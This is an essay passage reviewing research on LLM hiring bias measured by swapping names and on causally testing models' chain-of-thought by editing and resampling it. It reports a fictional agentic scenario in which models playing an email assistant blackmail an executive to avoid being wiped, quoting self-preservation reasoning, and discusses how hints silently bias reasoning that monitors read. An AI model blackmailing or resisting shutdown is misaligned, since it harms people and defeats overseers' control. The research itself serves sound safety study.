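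Birth records also don't show what employers believe. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in five surveys what they associated with various names. On average, respondents thought people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. They still perceived a class difference when told how much education a person had, although the difference was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities. But the surveys asked about these impressions directly, and a recruiter skimming a résumé may never form them.

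Choosing names from more educated families weakens the signal of race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, compares the names DaQuan and Jabari. In New York birth records, about 92% of the boys with either name have Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. When Gaddis asked 7,881 people which race they associated with a name, they identified 91.8% of Black names from the least educated quarter as Black, but only 59.5% of those from the most educated quarter. If an experimenter switches to names like Jabari and the gap in callbacks narrows, employers may care about class, or they may not have realised that the applicant was supposed to be Black.

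Names also go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest an applicant's age. Bertrand and Mullainathan limited this problem by choosing names according to their frequency among babies born between 1974 and 1979.

### Whether race can change while all else stays fixed

Crabtree and colleagues describe two views of the link between race and class. In the first, the link contaminates the experiment, so researchers should look for names that differ only in race. In the second, assuming Black applicants are poor is part of how racial discrimination works, so removing the influence of class would remove some of the discrimination the experiment is meant to measure. The dispute resembles the one over whether to adjust for length when longer answers are also more informative.

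Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class that can be studied separately. An experimenter cannot assign a person a different race, but can vary some of these elements, or a cue such as a name. On this view, a name experiment measures the effect of one cue, and other experiments can vary the neighbourhood or level of education along with the name.

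Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2020), writing mainly about sex, raise a deeper objection. They argue that some of the features associated with a social category partly constitute it, rather than merely being caused by it, much as the rules of chess partly constitute being a bishop. If so, no experiment can switch the category while holding all those features fixed, because without them it would no longer be the same category. This problem is more serious than the vagueness of "the effect of length", which a fuller description of the edit can fix.

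Defenders of name experiments can accept this and still find the results useful. Changing the name is a well-defined edit, and it cut callbacks by a third. An applicant called Lakisha Washington faces that disadvantage whether employers are reacting to her race, her supposed class or both. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. Neumark adds that American law forbids employers to infer an applicant's unobserved qualities from race, so an employer who does so is also discriminating in the legal sense.

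This seems a good answer for anyone who wants to know how employers treat a particular cue, but it doesn't justify describing the result as the effect of race with everything else equal. It also doesn't settle which responses to a name are unfair. That depends on a judgement about what the category means and how people ought to treat its members.

### Adding a company to the prompt

Early studies of language models found little discrimination in hiring decisions when the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that the prompts were too simple. They took real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. To some prompts they also added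 a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from the careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors.

With the simple prompts, four open models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. With Meta's details added, all four favoured Black candidates, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first made these gaps disappear, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

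Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The racial gap is the reverse of the one among employers in Boston and Chicago. Karvonen and Marks wondered whether Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. The instructions against bias might also have led the models to overcorrect. Every prompt included those instructions, so the results apply only to models told not to discriminate.

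Changing the name was an equally small edit in the simple and realistic prompts, so the edit itself can't explain why the results differed. An investigator who changes only the name can still learn little about how a model behaves in use if the rest of the prompt is unlike the prompts used in practice. The details added to the realistic prompts may also have moved candidates closer to the models' threshold for an interview, where a small preference changes more decisions. Comparing log odds, as Højmark and colleagues did, instead of interview rates would help distinguish a stronger preference from a shift in the threshold. Even the realistic prompts typically lacked a detailed job description, which Karvonen and Marks acknowledge as a limitation.

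Karvonen and Marks also signalled race without a name, by adding membership of a college's alumni network to the résumé. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided affiliations because they can convey more than race, and Karvonen and Marks concede that a college also suggests prestige and academic focus.

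To check what the models were responding to, they edited the models' activations, much as Fein and colleagues did to correct for length. They used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the direction that distinguishes White from Black people. They then set every candidate's position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, rather than removing the direction entirely, and did the same for sex. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges. The models therefore seem to process the colleges partly through the same internal direction as the racial cues in the scenarios. But if the models also associated those cues, some of which were names, with class, the direction may represent class as well as race.

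### Names in real conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI's researchers used real user requests instead of artificial prompts in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). They changed only the name that the chatbot had on record for the user and generated new replies. Another language model then searched for systematic differences between the replies. The quality was about the same whatever the name. When the name did change the reply, the change reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1% of the time, most often in open-ended tasks such as writing stories.

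This result is compatible with Karvonen and Marks. In OpenAI's study the name belonged to the user, while in the hiring prompts it belonged to a candidate the model was judging. Averages over real requests also give most weight to common tasks. If only a tiny share of users ask a chatbot to screen job candidates, even a large bias in screening would barely affect the average. Developers therefore need a sample of real requests to study typical use, and realistic hiring prompts, either constructed or collected, to study hiring.

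### Where the judgements diverge

Changing the name on a résumé can show that a model treats two candidates differently, but not how it reaches its decisions. The model's written reasoning may not show this either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked instead for differences in what the model's reasoning focused on. They used Karvonen and Marks's prompts with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They selected eight résumés for which the model's answers varied between attempts; on average, 46% of the answers favoured an interview. They sampled 500 pieces of reasoning for each combination of résumé and name, or 16,000 in all.

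They then grouped similar sentences into clusters, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones. From each sentence in the reasoning, they had the model write the rest again once and recorded its new decision. The effect of a cluster C is

the average over sentences sᵢ in C of [ P(yes | reasoning up to and including sᵢ) − P(yes | reasoning up to sᵢ₋₁) ].

One new decision is weak evidence of a single sentence's effect, but the average over many similar sentences is more reliable. The table shows some of the results.

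| Typical sentence | Change in chance of an interview (points) |
|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +1.2 to +7.5, depending on the résumé |
| "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets." | +3.6 |
| "So maybe he's overqualified." | +1.0 to +1.3 |
| "So maybe he's too senior." | −2.7 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 |

Macar and colleagues interpret the first sentence as a reminder that the decision concerns only an interview, not a job, so the standard need not be very high. They also say that descriptions of a candidate as overqualified strongly encourage rejection, but on four résumés the explicit statement that the candidate was overqualified slightly raised the chance of an interview. The measure compares a sentence with the reasoning just before it, so an earlier remark about the candidate's senior positions may already have had most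 of the effect. For the same reason, "Therefore, the answer is no" has almost no effect, although a rejection follows it 99% of the time.

The name changed how often some of these sentences appeared. On six of the eight résumés, the reminder about the interview was more common with a Black woman's name than with a White man's. Across all the clusters, sentences that favoured an interview tended to be more common with the Black woman's name, consistent with the bias Karvonen and Marks found. The correlation was weak (r = 0.25), so most of the variation in how often the sentences appeared was unrelated to their effects.

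Only the name in the prompt changed, so the name caused the difference. Comparing the sampled reasoning shows which considerations became more or less frequent. Reading the reasoning for a single candidate would reveal only plausible remarks about seniority and skills.

Macar and colleagues also estimated how much of the name's effect passes through the written reasoning. They used a regression to predict each decision from the name and from whether each of 16 kinds of sentence appeared. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference between the Black woman and the White man, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This estimate is less reliable than the effects in the table because the regression doesn't use the resampled decisions. Some of the 16 kinds also include sentences that already lean toward an answer, such as "So maybe yes."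 These could seem to account for the name's effect even if the name affected the decision by another route, because they reveal the outcome early. A more direct test would be to take reasoning written for one candidate and have the model finish it under the other name.

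## Editing or resampling a model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its decision, as it did with the résumés, or state a motive that has no influence on what the model does. Developers who monitor reasoning for bad intentions need to know which stated motives affect the model's behavior. To test a motive, an investigator can replace the sentence that states it with one they wrote themselves and let the model continue. The investigator can also cut the reasoning off just before that sentence, have the model continue many times, and compare the results.

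### A stated motive for blackmail

Macar and colleagues used the second method on a fictional scenario adapted from Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025). An AI system called Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Models playing Alex sometimes threaten to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

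For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence, and a language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Let Sᵢ be the original sentence at position i and Tᵢ the sentence the model writes there instead. The importance of Sᵢ is

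D[ P(outcome | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ P(outcome | Sᵢ) ],

with the same earlier sentences on both sides. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Two sentences differ in meaning if the similarity of their embeddings is below the median.

This measure can miss an effect if the model makes the same point again a few sentences later. The researchers therefore look for the sentence in the new continuation that most resembles Sᵢ. If it is similar enough, they resample from that position, and they repeat this until the idea is gone. The resilience of Sᵢ is

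the number of rounds in a row in which maxⱼ sim(Sᵢ, Tⱼ) > τ,

where Tⱼ runs over the sentences of the latest continuation and τ is the median similarity. A second measure, importance++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

D[ P(outcome | no sentence from position i onwards resembles Sᵢ) ‖ P(outcome | Sᵢ) ].

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and its alternatives were equally likely, a divergence of that size would mean a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about his affair, scored higher. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are justifications after the fact, and that the decision comes from spotting leverage and making a plan.

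The low figure for self-preservation is more convincing than the contrast with plans. All kinds of sentence scored about the same on the first importance measure. The contrast appears only when the researchers discard continuations in which the idea returns, which they can do only after seeing the rest of the reasoning. Reasoning that never contains anything like a plan to threaten Kyle is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so plans will score highly almost by definition. The same selection would probably exaggerate the effect of self-preservation too, but that effect was near zero. Inserting extra sentences about self-preservation also made almost no difference, whether the model or someone else had written them.

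However, removing the sentence about survival does not necessarily remove the motive it states. The emails still announce the wipe, and the prompt still tells Alex to consider what its situation means for its goals. A plan to threaten Kyle "unless he cancels the wipe" also implies the goal without stating it. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't consider it definitive. Rewriting the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex would test the motive more directly.

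### A randomised experiment on sentences

Resampling gives stronger evidence than observation alone because all the continuations share the same earlier text, and the model draws the next sentence at random from those it might write there. The earlier text therefore can't explain why continuations that express doubt end differently from those that don't. It could explain such a difference between separate pieces of reasoning, since one that expresses doubt may have been gentler from the start.

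But the experiment randomises sentences rather than their meanings. Suppose that 75% of the sentences expressing doubt also mention that the user only asked for replies to emails, compared with 25% of the other sentences. If that reminder lowers the chance of blackmail by 40 percentage points and doubt itself has no effect, doubt will still appear to lower it by 20 points. Selecting sentences by meaning doesn't separate the two effects. Fong and Grimmer make the same point about experiments that randomly assign people to read different texts. Such experiments need the extra assumption, given in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, that the other influential parts of a text are unrelated to the feature of interest.

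Resampling also works poorly for sentences the model rarely writes. If the model raises an ethical concern at a given point only 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 continuations will include such a sentence. An investigator can insert one by hand, but the result may be weak evidence of how the model usually reasons.

A model with fixed weights computes its next words from the text alone, so a sentence in a given place has the same effect whether the model or an investigator wrote it. If resampled and handwritten sentences have different effects, the sentences must differ.

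### Sentences from the model and from elsewhere

Macar and colleagues directly compared off-policy and on-policy insertions. They inserted sentences that might deter blackmail by raising doubts, alternatives, consequences or ethical concerns, or by calling for a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model propose many next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

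The off-policy sentences had effects near zero on the rate of blackmail, while the resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases reducing blackmail by 100%. The results were similar when the researchers inserted the sentences at random positions instead of the most important ones, and in a second scenario, about whistleblowing. The two kinds of sentence differed far less in their immediate effects. The table shows how often the model ignored an inserted sentence and how often its plan shifted, based on the reasoning just before and after the insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

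| Inserted sentence | Plan shifts (blackmail) | Ignored (blackmail) | Plan shifts (whistleblowing) | Ignored (whistleblowing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 67.4% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 14.0% |
| From another model | 64.2% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 25.7% |
| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 17.8% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but its plan shifted almost as often after off-policy sentences as after resampled ones. So being ignored can't be the only reason off-policy sentences hardly changed the outcome.

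Many of the shifts may have had nothing to do with deterring blackmail. In one printed example, the model is considering the passcode needed for the wipe when the researchers insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considers telling Kyle's colleagues about his affair. This counts as a plan shift, but it brings the model closer to exploiting the affair. The table also lacks a row for reasoning without an insertion, and a model weighing its options may often change plans within the 128 characters the comparison covers even without one.

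The resampled sentences may also have differed in content from the handwritten ones. In another example, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." This is an objection to a particular idea, which the model then drops. "Actually, I'm not sure about this," one of the handwritten sentences, could refer to almost anything. Sentences from the same model's other reasoning did no better than handwritten ones, so a familiar style is evidently not enough. Sentences that Macar and colleagues chose with the help of the model's own probabilities were also less effective than resampled ones. Testing equally specific handwritten objections would show whether relevance to the preceding text explains the difference.

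The off-policy result is still useful to a developer who wants to prevent blackmail by inserting standard reminders into a model's reasoning, because those reminders would also be off-policy. But it is poor evidence of whether the model's own doubts affect its behavior. Human reference translations had a similar limitation in tests of translation systems.

### Answers that survive a mistake

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had earlier relied on off-policy edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For each multiple-choice question, they sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, usually three to six sentences long, from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. They either cut the reasoning short or had another model put a mistake into one sentence and the original model write the rest. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over the positions of the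 cut or mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% / 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% / 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% / 90% | 5% | 11% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% / 96% | 2% | 7% |

Lanham and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the answer was fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the simplest form of a similar rule, also from Lanham and colleagues, by replacing all the reasoning with three dots and calling the original reasoning unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

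An unchanged answer can also mean that the model corrected the inserted mistake. The reasoning would then have a causal role that the test misses. This objection doesn't apply to cuts, which leave nothing to correct. The model evidently didn't need its reasoning on easy science questions, but that reasoning could still accurately describe how it reached its answers. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to check.

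A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the model generates new reasoning after the inserted mistake, and some answers would change even if the sentence were left alone. This probably happens most on the algebra questions, where the model is wrong more often than right. Macar and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing many continuations that include the sentence to many that don't.

Newer reasoning models very often correct mistakes inserted into their reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on 600 mathematics problems that all of them had solved. They made seven kinds of change, including wrong steps, false theorems and unrelated text from Wikipedia, at five points in each model's reasoning, and sampled eight continuations each time. Most models still got the right answer in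 at least five of the eight continuations in nearly every case. On logic problems, the accuracy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. The accuracy of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

The inserted text clearly affected what QwQ-32B wrote next, even though a rule that treats reasoning as irrelevant when the answer stays the same would miss this. After an inserted wrong step, its remaining reasoning on the mathematics problems grew by 16%. Across the models, expressions of doubt such as "Wait, no" became more common just after most kinds of change and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Adding only the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in the reasoning raised the success rate on logic problems by an average of 20.5 points. An edit by hand can therefore have a large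 effect if it prompts something the model is already inclined to do.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. Sentences expressing doubt normally made up 15.3% of the reasoning, but only 6.8% of the paraphrased text and 7.6% of what the models wrote after it. In one comparison, early paraphrasing also shortened the reasoning by about 60% for four of the five models. von Recum and colleagues conclude that removing doubt makes models less likely to correct themselves. Some of the loss in accuracy may have come from altered content, since a language model judged that 7% of a sample of the mathematical paraphrases were not equivalent to the originals. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, but their model wrote only a few sentences of reasoning, which left little room for self-correction.

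Macar and colleagues also found the reverse of the blackmail pattern on mathematics problems, where the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. They suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. An objection to blackmail has to fit the plan, whereas "check the sign" is useful in many calculations.

### Open and silent corrections

One way to tell a correction from indifference is to check whether the model explains why it rejected the inserted text. Han, Lee and Do (2026) did this in *RFEval* for 12 open models and 7,186 problems. They began each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, and counted the output as inconsistent if the model changed course without identifying the flaw.

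Han and colleagues judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful, mostly because of inconsistencies after the flawed argument. Only 24% of outputs on programming problems and 28% on mathematics problems passed, compared with 70% on legal questions. They think this is because a problem with one right answer forces the model to abandon the flawed argument, often silently. Silent correction is a concern for anyone who monitors reasoning, because the text doesn't explain the change, but silent correction doesn't show that the model ignored the argument.

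However, their overall score doesn't fully separate robustness from unfaithfulness. A model passes only if the inserted argument also changes the position in its later reasoning or its answer, so a model that clearly explains the flaw and returns to its original answer fails. The separate figures for consistency are more useful than the combined score.

Models might also resist edits because they recognise that someone has tampered with their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in four recent open models. The models detected changes no better than chance without a warning and usually only slightly better with one, and they were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. When told that a step had been inserted, they located an irrelevant one in 42.5 to 89.5%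 of cases on one benchmark, but they could rarely locate a paraphrased or deleted step.

A model can reject a sentence as irrelevant or wrong without suspecting that someone else wrote it, so these results don't rule out correction. Models may also register differences they don't report. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' activations to distinguish paraphrased from original reasoning, and the classifiers were up to 99.6% accurate. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it.

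### Editing the text or the activations

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) report in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that text edits can overstate a step's role as well as understate it. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, chains of two to six lookups among invented facts and had it write down each result. They then replaced one result with another that led to a different, known final answer. The model gave that answer 88.2% of the time.

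They also left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the same words with those from a run in which the model had written the other result. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they changed activations at a random place. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, while the rate for text edits stayed 9 to 19 points higher.

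Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much the model relies on its stated steps, but changing activations may understate it. They copied activations at one layer at a time, which leaves traces of the original word in the layers below, and those traces can still affect later words. Even when they changed the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, the model gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The text edit is also the more direct test of what the model would do if it had written a different result.

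The 88.2% contrasts sharply with the near-perfect recovery of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested, even though the edited step was wrong in both cases. Qwen3-4B had to write one short result per line, so it had little opportunity to question a step. How often a model follows a false step therefore depends on the format and task as well as the model.

### Reasoning written under a hint

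Text can also carry the influence of something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence, its first two, and so on into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point.

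The more of this reasoning Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many of the model's choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. If so, a monitor looking for a single false statement may not find one.

The rise alone is weak evidence about the hint because the researchers had selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. The chance of an answer tends to rise along any reasoning selected for reaching it, with or without a hint. Unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would provide a comparison. Better evidence comes from their full set of samples, in which the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. The questions were the same, so the hint caused the difference. If doubt helps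 models correct mistakes, as von Recum and colleagues found, the hint could lead to a wrong answer partly by reducing doubt.
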